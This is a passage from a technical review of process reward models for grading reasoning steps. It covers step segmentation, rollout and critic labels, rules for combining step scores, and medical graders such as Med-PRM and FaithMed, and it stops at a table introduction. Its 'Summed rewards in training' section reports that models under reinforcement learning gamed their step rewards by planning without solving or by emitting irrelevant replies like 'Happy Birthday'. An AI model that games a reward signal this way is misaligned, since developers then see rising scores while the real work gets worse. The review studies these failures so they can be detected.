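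Rewarding the tagged steps creates a further difficulty. Wang and colleagues divide the reward for a correct final answer equally among the steps, then add a separate reward for the quality of each step. If the model tags a correct solution as four steps, each gets 0.25 for the answer. If it tags the same solution as ten steps, each gets 0.1, but the quality rewards are not divided this way. The number of tags therefore changes how much the final answer counts relative to the quality of the steps, even if the reasoning stays the same.

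### Cuts where the model is uncertain

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, cut where the model was unsure what to write next. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Let q be the question and sᵢ the i-th token of the answer. The model's confidence at that point is

cᵢ = p(sᵢ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

and a step ends at token i if cᵢ < τ. Liu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 2% of the tokens in their data fell below it. They took this figure from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. That is a loose analogy, and other texts may need a different threshold.

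The cuts fell in very different places from line breaks. In one set of mathematics solutions, only 2.7% of the cuts were at line breaks, while 21% were in formulas, which made up about 4% of the tokens. In computer code, 80% of the cuts were in comments, which made up only about 20% of the lines. Most of these comments planned the lines that came next. So the method seems to find places where the model is making a decision.

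It can also reduce the number of steps to label. The programs in the coding data averaged 14.4 lines but 5.69 steps. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues produced training data for less than 70% of the cost of two earlier methods. Those methods also used more continuations per step or several models, so segmentation alone doesn't explain the saving. Their reward model did best in three of four best-of-N tests in mathematics, but it also differed from the other models in more than segmentation.

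A separate test suggests that exactly where the cuts fall matters little once a reward model is trained. Liu and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, and varied only where in each solution the models gave scores.

| Reward model | Accuracy at its usual points | Accuracy at five random points |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, based on Llama | 90.5% (low confidence) | 90.2% |
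| AdaptiveStep, based on Mistral | 85.8% (low confidence) | 87.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 86.5% (line breaks) | 86.2% |
| ER-PRM | 88.7% (line breaks) | 87.7% |

Other researchers measure uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible next token v. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, whichever one the model then picks. With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. *Believe Your Model* (2026) first cut the text wherever entropy exceeded 0.672. This made the steps too short, so it added a minimum length of 200 tokens, which means the cuts depend on length as well as entropy.

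Cuts based on uncertainty often split equations, according to Belkhiter and colleagues, and they require access to the model's probabilities, which a doctor's note doesn't include. A language model could calculate how predictable each word of the note was, but this would measure the model's uncertainty, not the doctor's. Uncertainty also doesn't reliably indicate mistakes. A writer who firmly believes that a normal D-dimer rules out a clot will write sentence 8 without hesitation.

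### StepWiser: cuts by purpose

A language model can also cut a finished text into steps by following written instructions. *StepWiser*, by Xiong and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this approach. Its instructions state the earlier definition of a step as three rules: unified purpose, logical cohesion and clear transition. A single purpose might be setting up an equation or doing a self-contained calculation, and a transition might be moving from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

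Under these rules, the doctor's note might become four chunks: the patient's condition (sentences 1–4), the possible causes (5–6), the tests for a clot (7–9), and the diagnosis and treatment (10–12). Another reader could reasonably put sentence 10 with the tests, since it gives their results.

Having a large model cut every solution into steps would take a lot of compute, so Xiong and colleagues taught small models to mark their own steps. They took 20,000 mathematics problems, had a small model write 16 solutions to each, and kept up to four correct ones. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, then made eight attempts at cutting each solution according to the rules. Xiong and colleagues discarded any version that changed the original text or broke the required format. This check catches copying errors but doesn't show whether the step boundaries are sensible. They then trained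 the small model on the remaining examples.

The trained models wrote fewer, larger steps and did not become less accurate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average fell from 9.6 steps with blank lines to 6.0, while its accuracy on MATH-500 went from 44.2% to 44.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 9.9 to 6.8, and its accuracy stayed at 73.3%.

**Training the judge.** Xiong and colleagues then trained a second model to judge the steps. To label a step, they had the first model complete the solution 16 times from the end of that step. The share of correct completions, Qᵢ, estimates the chance of success after step i. They tried three ways of turning it into a label:

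- The absolute rule calls a step good if Qᵢ > 0, meaning that at least one completion was correct.
- The ratio rule calls it good if Qᵢ / Qᵢ₋₁ > γ, with γ set to 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.
- The progress rule calls it good if Qᵢ + α(Bᵢ − Bᵢ₋₁) > 0. Here B = 1 − (1 − Q)⁴ is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and α is a weight (0.4 for the smaller model, 0.8 for the larger).

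Suppose a step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 30%. The ratio is 0.5, so the step counts as bad under the ratio rule. It counts as good under the absolute rule. It also counts as good under the progress rule, because the fall in B is too small to outweigh the remaining 30%.

The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the step's label and 0 if not. Under the absolute rule, 70% of the smaller model's steps were labeled good, so a judge could have scored well by approving almost everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained it on equal numbers of good and bad steps.

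The judges were tested on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 mathematics solutions in which people marked the first mistake. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with correct final answers and its accuracy on those with wrong ones. The best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9. A classifier of the same size that used the same labelling rule scored 39.7, but it was trained by ordinary fine-tuning and wrote no analysis.

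**Testing the segmentation.** To see how much the cuts contributed, Xiong and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter judges on steps cut at blank lines.

| Judge and labelling rule | ProcessBench score, blank lines | ProcessBench score, cuts by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, absolute rule | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Classifier, ratio rule | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, absolute rule | 32.4 | 36.1 |
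| Reinforcement learning, ratio rule | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Cutting by purpose made almost no difference to the classifiers' scores but added 4 to 5 points to the scores of judges trained by reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to uninformative steps. For the judge in the last row, cutting by purpose helped more than the written analysis, which added about 2 points, but less than reinforcement learning. The judge's score fell by 13 points when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a fixed set of selected examples.

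The clearer benefit of cutting by purpose was that labelling took less computation. Cutting by purpose produced 3.46 million steps to label, 37% fewer than the 5.46 million produced by cutting at blank lines. Each step needs 16 completions, so this saves a lot of computation. Even with the larger steps, labelling for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight graphics processors.

Xiong and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, because labelling all the steps was too expensive. Splitting a solution from such a model at blank lines often produces more than 150 steps. The researchers expect splitting by purpose to help even more with these models.

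### Separating a mistake from its correction

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) worked with these longer solutions in *Beyond the First Error*. They decided against cutting at double line breaks because this split coherent thoughts and left too many steps to label. Instead, they replaced every line break with a space, so that the old layout could not guide the new cuts, and had a language model divide the text again. The model joined closely related sentences, kept separate ideas apart, and limited the number and length of the steps. Yang and colleagues used about 2,000 solutions divided this way to train a 7-billion-parameter model to divide its own reasoning.

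Step boundaries matter here because Yang and colleagues wanted to give models credit for correcting themselves. Departing from the first-error rule, they count a step after a mistake as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as wrong if it builds on the mistake. A grader can apply their rule only if the mistake and its correction are in different steps.

Yang and colleagues tested three existing reward models on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The models judged 79% to 98% correctly when every step was sound, but only 27% to 88% when the solution contained a mistake that was later corrected. The new reward model, choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the best existing model. This does not show that the new way of dividing solutions into steps was better, because the labels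 were new too. In a closer comparison with labels based on completions, both reward models were trained on the same solutions, so the difference in their results came from the labels.

Each additional step can also add computing time. In that comparison, labelling nearly a million steps, with eight completions for each, took about 23,040 hours of GPU time, or roughly 83 seconds per step.

### Twelve sentences, four chunks or three stages

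The doctor's note shows how much step size affects the grades. A grader could mark it as twelve sentences, as the four chunks above, or as three professional stages: assessment (sentences 1–4), diagnosis (5–10) and treatment (11–12). A step is wrong if it contains any mistake, as in StepWiser's instructions to its judge.

| Granularity | Share of steps that are wrong | Completions needed at 16 per step | What the grader marks as wrong |
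|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sentences | 1 in 12 (8%) | 192 | Sentence 8 |
| 4 chunks | 1 in 4 (25%) | 64 | Sentences 7–9 |
| 3 stages | 1 in 3 (33%) | 48 | Sentences 5–10 |

The same mistake makes up 8% of the note's steps if each step is a sentence and 33% if each step is a stage, so error rates from studies that use steps of different sizes are not comparable. A grader who approved every step without reading it would be right 92% of the time with sentences and 67% with stages.

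Automatic labelling needs a quarter as many completions when the note is cut into stages rather than sentences. A human grader would save less work, because she would still have to read the whole note.

Larger steps make the feedback less precise. A doctor told that the diagnosis stage was wrong may be puzzled, since it ended with the right diagnosis. A written explanation can restore the lost detail. StepWiser's judge, for example, has to explain any error it finds, so it could reject the chunk about tests and still identify sentence 8 as the error. Judging the whole chunk also lets it consider the D-dimer result and the conclusion together.

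Labels based on completions can miss the mistake if the steps are too large. Suppose a language model continues the note from the end of sentence 8. It may repeat the claim that there is no clot and reach a wrong diagnosis, which would correctly count against the sentence. If the step instead runs to the end of sentence 9, the model's input already includes the ultrasound result. Almost every completion will then reach the right diagnosis, and the whole step will look good.

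### Evidence from outside mathematics

Nearly all the measured effects of granularity come from mathematics. Li and colleagues included science questions and coding problems in their main tests, but compared ways of cutting only on mathematics problems. For coding, Liu and colleagues reported where the cuts fell and how many there were, but did not compare reward models trained on different cuts. Belkhiter and colleagues counted steps in answers to science questions, but did not test whether another division would work better.

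Tests on medical text are rare. The closest is *FaithMed* (2026), which trained models to reason from medical evidence and compared process rewards for individual steps with those for a whole attempt. Step-level rewards raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 8.7 points for one with 4 billion. The gains were 6.1 and 5.3 points when the models had been fine-tuned first. Whole-attempt rewards, combined with outcome rewards, helped in some settings but helped little or not at all after fine-tuning, and sometimes made results worse.

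This finding is compatible with the mathematics results, in which larger steps often worked better, because *FaithMed* compared steps with whole attempts, while Xiong and colleagues compared small steps with somewhat larger ones. Both results are consistent with a preference for medium-sized steps, but neither shows whether a hospital should grade a note by sentence, by chunk or by stage.

None of these studies compared ways of cutting a legal text. The programs that look for sentences or transition words would run on a court judgment without changes, but the rules in *StepWiser* would need new examples, since the existing ones are about equations and calculations.

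## Grading each step and combining the grades

After cutting a text into steps, a developer needs a grade for each step and a rule for combining the grades into one score. The grades, or labels, come from four main sources: human experts, a language model acting as a critic, rollouts that start from each step, and the gain in a model's probability of giving the correct answer. Experts and critics read and judge each step. The other two methods measure how the step changes the chance of a correct answer, which even an unsound step can raise.

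### Experts and critics

Researchers check the other kinds of label against human ones, but human labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues could use a short test to recruit labellers because many people can check school mathematics. In medicine or law, each label takes a professional's time, and professionals often disagree.

A critic reads the problem and the steps so far, then judges the latest step. It needs only written instructions, so developers can use it in any field. In medicine, they can add a clinical guideline or, as in *FaithMed*, a rubric for how a doctor should look for and apply evidence.

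Critics make many mistakes, which can be hard to see from accuracy alone. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K. The model agreed with the human labels about 79% of the time. But only 11% of the steps contained an error, so a critic that approved every step would have agreed 89% of the time.

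*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could move a critic's score by 3 to 4 points. Some critics solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space. A little training fixed most of these problems. The researchers had a model write critiques, kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels, and trained critics on those, using about 8,000 step labels in total. The trained critics beat classifiers trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K by 8 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 4.5 on coding problems, although the training data contained only mathematics.

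### Rollouts from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without human labellers. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. As *StepWiser* later did, they had a model complete the solution N times from the end of step i. If aⱼ is the answer that completion j reaches and a* is the known correct answer, the step's *soft label* is

yᵢ = (number of completions with aⱼ = a*) / N.

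The *hard label* is 1 if at least one completion reaches a*, and 0 if none does.

*Math-Shepherd* used eight completions per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. When the resulting process reward model chose among 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning with the process reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when using an outcome reward model.

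The researchers also labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, since a model with enough attempts will sometimes recover from a bad step, while the soft labels kept improving.

### The gain in the answer's probability

A cheaper method doesn't need completions. After each step, a program calculates how probable the model finds the known answer. Li and colleagues, who used this method to shorten reasoning, not to find mistakes, define the model's confidence after step k as

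ℓₖ = (1/|a*|) log p(a* | x, s₁, …, sₖ),

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₖ are the steps so far and |a*| is the length of the answer in tokens. The gain from step k is

Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ).

A step that only restores the model's earlier confidence therefore gets no credit. Most steps gained almost nothing, and only 4% gained more than 0.5.

### How an unsound step earns a high grade

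In the chest-pain note, the unsound step was "His troponin is normal too, so he has not had a heart attack." A sound step would have been "His troponin is normal, but it is too early to rule out a heart attack, so I will repeat the test."

Suppose the man has acid reflux, and that is the diagnosis in the answer key. For simplicity, the answer counts as one token, and the model's highest confidence so far is 0.60. With invented but plausible numbers, the two steps might score as follows.

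| Measure | Unsound step | Sound step |
|---|---|---|
| Completions that reach "acid reflux" | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Soft label | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "acid reflux" before the step | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "acid reflux" after the step | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gain in log-probability | 0.41 | 0 |

The unsound step dismisses a heart attack, the main alternative, so nearly every completion goes on to diagnose reflux. The sound step leaves that possibility open, and some completions diagnose a heart attack. Both steps get the same hard label, and the other measures give the dangerous, unsound step a higher grade. If the man had been having a heart attack, the unsound step would have earned a low grade, even though the doctor had the same evidence and made the same inference.

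Both methods therefore measure how promising a step is, which researchers call its *value*. Value is useful for choosing which of several partial solutions to continue, but it is a poor substitute for correctness if the aim is to teach a model to reason soundly.

### Noise in rollout labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from three sources. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first mistake in a solution, and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from seven sets.

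| Source of labels | Solutions labelled | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Critic | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding mistakes, although there were far fewer of them. In best-of-8 selection the ranking was reversed, and none of the three beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N selection gives credit only for the final answer, and the model that wrote the solutions often reached correct answers through faulty steps. A reward model therefore scores lower for correctly rejecting such solutions. On these solutions in ProcessBench, a reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the mistake only 3.8% of the time, while one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time. A good best-of-N result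 is thus weak evidence that a reward model can grade steps.

Rollout labels can be wrong because a model may recover from a bad step, which makes the step look good, or fail after a good step, which makes it look bad. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared rollout labels with human labels on PRM800K, using seven models to write the completions. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, and the model with 32 billion parameters did no better than those with 1.5 billion. These rates are well below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, perhaps because PRM800K contains harder problems.

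The labels also depend on which model writes the completions, although a step's correctness should not. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two different models, only 79% of the steps got the same label from both, and agreement was lower on longer solutions.

Combining sources of step labels helps. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions whose first mistake was at the same step according to both rollouts and a critic. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the critic's labels. They also got the best results by calling a step wrong only if all eight rollouts failed. Xie and colleagues had a language model discard successful rollouts that had explicitly corrected the step being graded, which raised agreement with human labels to at most 71%.

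Stronger critic models may make much of this unnecessary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when given only instructions, while their best reward model, trained on filtered labels, scored 78.3.

### Work without a known answer

Rollouts and probability gains both require a known answer, a*. A medical exam question has one, but the task of writing a research plan or a legal memo usually doesn't. Several good plans may share no wording, so the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is going well.

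Even when the diagnosis is settled, its wording causes difficulties. "Acid reflux" and "gastro-oesophageal reflux" can refer to the same illness, but a model may assign one phrase a much higher probability than the other. This is less of a problem with rollouts, because a second model can identify phrases that mean the same thing.

A developer could also have a critic grade each completion instead of using an answer key, but the step labels would then contain the critic's errors as well as the noise from the rollouts. Asking the critic to grade the step directly is simpler, so in open-ended work most labels have to come from experts and critics.

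### From step scores to one score

To rank whole responses, a developer has to combine the step scores. Five rules are common:

- The *minimum* takes the lowest step score.
- The *product* multiplies the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct.
- The *mean* averages the scores.
- The *last-step* rule uses only the final score.
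- The *sum* adds the scores.

Suppose chain A has four convincing steps and one doubtful one, with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95. Chain B has no step as convincing as those four, but it has no obvious weak point either, with scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70.

| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.29 | B |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.78 | A |
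| Last step | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Sum | 4.10 | 3.90 | A |

The number of steps can also change which chain wins. If the writer of chain B spells out five more steps at the start, each scoring 0.80, its product falls to 0.09 and its sum rises to 7.90. Chain A now wins under the product and chain B under the sum, reversing both results. The minimum stays the same, and the mean barely changes. Developers who use the product or the sum are therefore also grading how the reasoning is divided into steps.

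The *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes most of this effect. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared it with the product on the same step scores, using each rule to choose among 32 solutions to each problem. The two rules chose different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems. On GSM8K, both rules gave 447 correct answers. On MATH, the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. A change in the chosen reasoning that barely affects accuracy may not matter in mathematics, but it would matter to a doctor reading the chosen explanation.

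Zheng also deleted a step from one candidate solution, rescored it and returned it to the pool. Across seven reward models, this changed which solution was chosen more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Deleting a step removes a number below 1 from the product, so leaving out part of an argument can raise its score.

Other comparisons in mathematics found small differences between the sensible rules for combining step scores. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), using the last step's score and multiplying all the step scores gave average accuracies within one percentage point of each other for all four models tested. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, and that taking the highest step score did badly because one good step can't make up for a mistake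 elsewhere. *SCAN* (2025) got better results by adding up the scores of all the responses that gave the same answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. This works only when different responses can give the same answer, which is rare for research plans.

The best rule also depends on where the labels came from. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in five sound steps, and rollouts put its chance of success at 0.5 after the first step, then 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The product of these scores is only 0.19, because it counts the same early uncertainty several times. The last score already takes the whole solution into account, though using it alone is largely a return to outcome grading. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for reward models trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum suited those trained on critic or human labels.

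None of the five rules takes the structure of an argument into account. A lawyer who offers two independent defences needs only one to succeed. If the steps of the first score 0.9 and 0.8 and those of the second score 0.9 and 0.3, taking the minimum of all four steps gives the whole argument 0.3. It would make more sense to take the minimum within each defence and then the higher of the two results, which is 0.8. The grader would then need to know which steps depend on which.

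### False alarms in long chains

Long chains often fail even when every step is sound and the grader is quite accurate. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, its errors are independent, and one failed step fails the chain. A sound chain of n steps then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Steps in a sound chain | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

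To pass 90% of sound thirty-step chains, the grader could wrongly fail only about one sound step in 285. Belkhiter and colleagues counted an average of 469 steps in one model's AIME solutions. At that length, a grader that wrongly failed one sound step in a thousand would fail 37% of sound solutions.

The grader could still help rank responses. Suppose it also catches 80% of wrong steps, and a thirty-step chain contains one wrong step. That chain passes 4.5% of the time, so a sound chain is almost five times as likely to pass. But the grader would be a bad way to decide which responses to accept, since it would reject nearly four out of five sound ones.

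A grader's errors are rarely independent. A grader that misunderstands a case may wrongly reject many of its steps, then make no mistakes on the next case. In the extreme, all the false alarms would fall in 5% of the chains, and the other 95% would pass whatever their length. A developer can measure how errors grow with length directly, by counting how many sound chains the grader fails.

Larger steps help by reducing the number of verdicts. Averaging the grades also reduces the effect of a single false alarm, but it reduces the effect of a real mistake too.

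### The first-error rule

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state the first-error rule formally. Let yₜ be 1 if the text up to the end of step t contains an error, and 0 otherwise. Then yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ, because adding text can't remove an error, and the whole solution is correct only if every yₜ is 0. They grade the text so far rather than each step alone because steps after a mistake inherit it, which makes it unclear what would count as a correct step.

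Stopping at the first mistake suits a proof, because one invalid step is enough to leave the conclusion unproved. It also saves labellers work. But late steps get few labels, so a reward model trained on this data has few examples of how long solutions end. If each step has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, labellers will reach the tenth step in only 39% of solutions and the thirtieth in 5%, even if every solution has at least thirty steps.

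The first-error rule doesn't suit reasoning that corrects an earlier mistake. In the note about the woman with the swollen calf, sentence 8 wrongly rules out a clot, and sentence 9 reports an ultrasound that shows one. The rule fails sentences 8 to 12, including the correct diagnosis and treatment. Yang and colleagues use a rule that gives credit for repairing a mistake, and it fails only sentence 8.

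Taking the minimum brings the same problem back even if every step has a fair label, because the note would get sentence 8's score whether or not the doctor noticed the mistake. The last-step rule would give full credit for the recovery but leave out the bad inference, which might harm the next patient. A developer has to decide whether the recovery or the bad inference matters more, and it may be best to report both scores.

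Reasoning models may correct themselves less often than they appear to, at least in mathematics. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what these models write after they first reach a candidate answer and found that they mostly confirm it and seldom correct it. The first-error rule may therefore misjudge fewer mathematical solutions than their frequent hesitation suggests. Doctors have more reason to change their minds, because new test results keep arriving.

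### Summed rewards in training

The rule for combining step grades matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit it. An early study, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, found that results depended heavily on how the step rewards were combined. Its process rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on the harder MATH problems.

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) showed how this goes wrong. The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train models on mathematics problems. The reward model gave high scores to opening steps that discussed how to approach a problem, and low scores to wrong calculations.

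Suppose a response has three planning steps that each score +0.5 and then a wrong calculation that scores −1. The credit for each step is:

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Plan | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Plan | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong calculation | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the grades are summed, training makes the opening step more likely even though the response failed, and adding planning steps would increase that step's credit further. The models learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 rounds, and by round 80 the average score on five sets of problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

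Cheng and colleagues instead credited each step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gave later steps nothing. Extra planning steps could then no longer raise the total. They implemented this by multiplying each reward rᵢ by a weight,

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and adding up the results as usual. When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest reward.

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
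|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step rewards only, minimum rule | 49.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum rule, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

With the minimum rule, training on step rewards also reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many rounds.

The minimum rule delayed the exploitation but didn't end it. With step rewards alone, the model began exploiting the reward model again at round 270, writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it judged each step without knowing whether anything followed. A short reply with no mistakes also has no low-scoring step for the minimum rule to pick out.

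In another run, Cheng and colleagues compared responses in a way that penalised those with more steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Training can therefore change how a model divides its reasoning into steps, as well as the reasoning itself.

Known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent most of this, but training could still fail. When the researchers doubled the step rewards in a run that also used known answers, training collapsed at round 365, after the model had begun producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. Developers in fields where they can't check even a tenth of the outcomes would need another way to notice when rewards rise while the work gets worse.

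## Clinical diagnosis

Graders in medicine have more reference material to check a step against than graders in most other fields without formal rules. Exam questions and published cases come with a known diagnosis, and guidelines, textbooks and research papers set out much of what a doctor should know. Developers have built graders on all of these and on lists of good clinical habits. They test the graders mostly on exam questions, especially MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

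### Checking steps against the medical literature

Med-PRM, a process reward model that Yun and colleagues released in 2025, has become the usual baseline for later medical graders. A program first retrieves clinical guidelines and research literature related to the question. The grader reads these along with the reasoning, then judges each step. For the chest-pain note, a guideline on when to repeat the troponin test would show the grader that the doctor ruled out a heart attack too early.

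Med-PRM's documents stay the same throughout, so the grader can't look up a claim that first appears halfway through the reasoning. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a verifier, Med-TIV, that can search medical abstracts and textbooks several times as it critiques a complete answer. It ends with one verdict on the whole answer, and in training it earned a reward when that verdict matched the answer's overall label. The training data came from Med-PRM and included step labels, but the researchers deliberately left these out. Med-TIV is thus closer to an outcome reward model, although its critique discusses individual steps.

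The experiment compared ways of choosing among up to 32 answers that a model with 7 billion parameters wrote to each MedQA question. MedS³ in the table is another medical process reward model, trained on labels from rollouts.

| How the answer was chosen | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 61.0% |
| Majority vote | 66.4% |
| MedS³ | 64.9% |
| Med-PRM | 70.0% |
| Med-TIV | 75.3% |

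The paper's headline gain of 23.5% is relative to a single answer, and majority voting alone achieves more than a third of it. Searching contributed little in a separate comparison, where a version of Med-TIV without the search tool reached 69.6% and the full version 70.5%, so most of the benefit came from reinforcement learning. Med-TIV's advantage over voting shrank when a stronger model with 32 billion parameters wrote the answers, with majority voting reaching 75.3% and Med-TIV 76.0%.

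### Training without an answer key

A doctor who needs a diagnosis today has no answer key, which rollouts and probability gains both require. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, use Med-PRM's step scores to choose a substitute. Their method works on unlabelled questions, including the test questions themselves:

1. The model writes many answers to a question, and Med-PRM scores every step.
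2. Each answer i gets the score of its worst step, Sᵢ, because one bad step can undermine a clinical conclusion.
3. A formula turns this into a voting weight, wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Sᵢ − β))), which is close to 0 for answers with a very weak step. The constants α and β set how sharply and where the weight rises.
4. The answer with the largest total weight becomes the provisional key, and training rewards every attempt that reached it.

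The step scores affect only which answer is chosen as the key, so every attempt that reached that answer earns the same reward, whether its reasoning was good or bad.

Fan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Besides MedQA, they tested it on MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), DDXPlus (lists of symptoms to diagnose) and the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test.

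| Training | Final choice | MedQA | MedMCQA | DDXPlus | MMLU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 68.3% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| None | Med-PRM's top score | 71.4% | 63.0% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| MAPLE | Majority vote | 68.3% | 63.0% | 78.0% | 90.5% |
| MAPLE | Med-PRM's top score | 73.0% | 66.0% | 83.0% | 85.2% |

Training towards the plain majority answer, the method MAPLE is meant to replace, gave 69.8%, 62.0%, 73.0% and 85.7%. MAPLE scored higher on three of the four sets when Med-PRM's top score decided the final answer. But on MedQA, MAPLE's training made no difference unless Med-PRM also picked the final answer. The differences may also amount to very few questions. The MedQA percentages are consistent with a test of 126 questions, where MAPLE's 1.6-point lead over Med-PRM alone would be two questions.

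### Grading the stages of evidence-based medicine

A step can be poor even if every statement in it is true, for instance if the doctor looked up the wrong thing or applied a study of adults to a child. *FaithMed* grades this kind of conduct with criteria that follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine: *ask* a clear clinical question, *acquire* evidence, *appraise* it, *apply* it to the patient and *assess* the whole decision.

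A step here is one turn, a passage of reasoning that ends in either a literature search or a final answer, so its boundaries are as clear as those of any other action. A grader checks different stages at different turns. The first turn must meet the criteria for asking, and any turn that ends in a search must meet those for acquiring. Once the model has received some evidence, its turns must also meet the criteria for appraising and applying. The turn that gives the answer must meet those for assessing.

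Clinicians helped to draft 26 yes-or-no criteria, and a language model graded 300 attempts against them. An automatic procedure then merged criteria that nearly always went together, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed those that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of attempts met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. Removing criteria that almost all attempts meet makes sense for training, since they do little to separate good attempts from bad ones, but it is riskier for safety because a check that doctors rarely miss may be the most harmful one to miss.

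**The reward.** Let Jₘ be 1 if a turn meets criterion m and 0 if it doesn't. The turn's process reward is

r = Σₘ (Jₘ − μₘ),

where μₘ is the average of Jₘ among comparable turns. Comparable turns come from other attempts at the same question in which the model had seen similar evidence. Suppose six of eight opening turns restate the question clearly, but only two narrow it to something specific. A turn that does both earns 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. A turn that only restates the question earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the model gains little from meeting an easy criterion.

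Training uses *advantages*, which measure how far a reward lies above or below the average of its comparison group, in standard deviations. Turn k of attempt i receives

Aᵢₖ = Aᵢ(outcome) + λ Aᵢₖ(process),

where the outcome advantage depends on whether the final answer was right and is the same for every turn. The weight λ is only 0.05, so the final answer still counts for most of the credit.

The table shows how a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored on each stage. The last column gives the drop, in points, when the researchers left that stage's criteria out of the reward.

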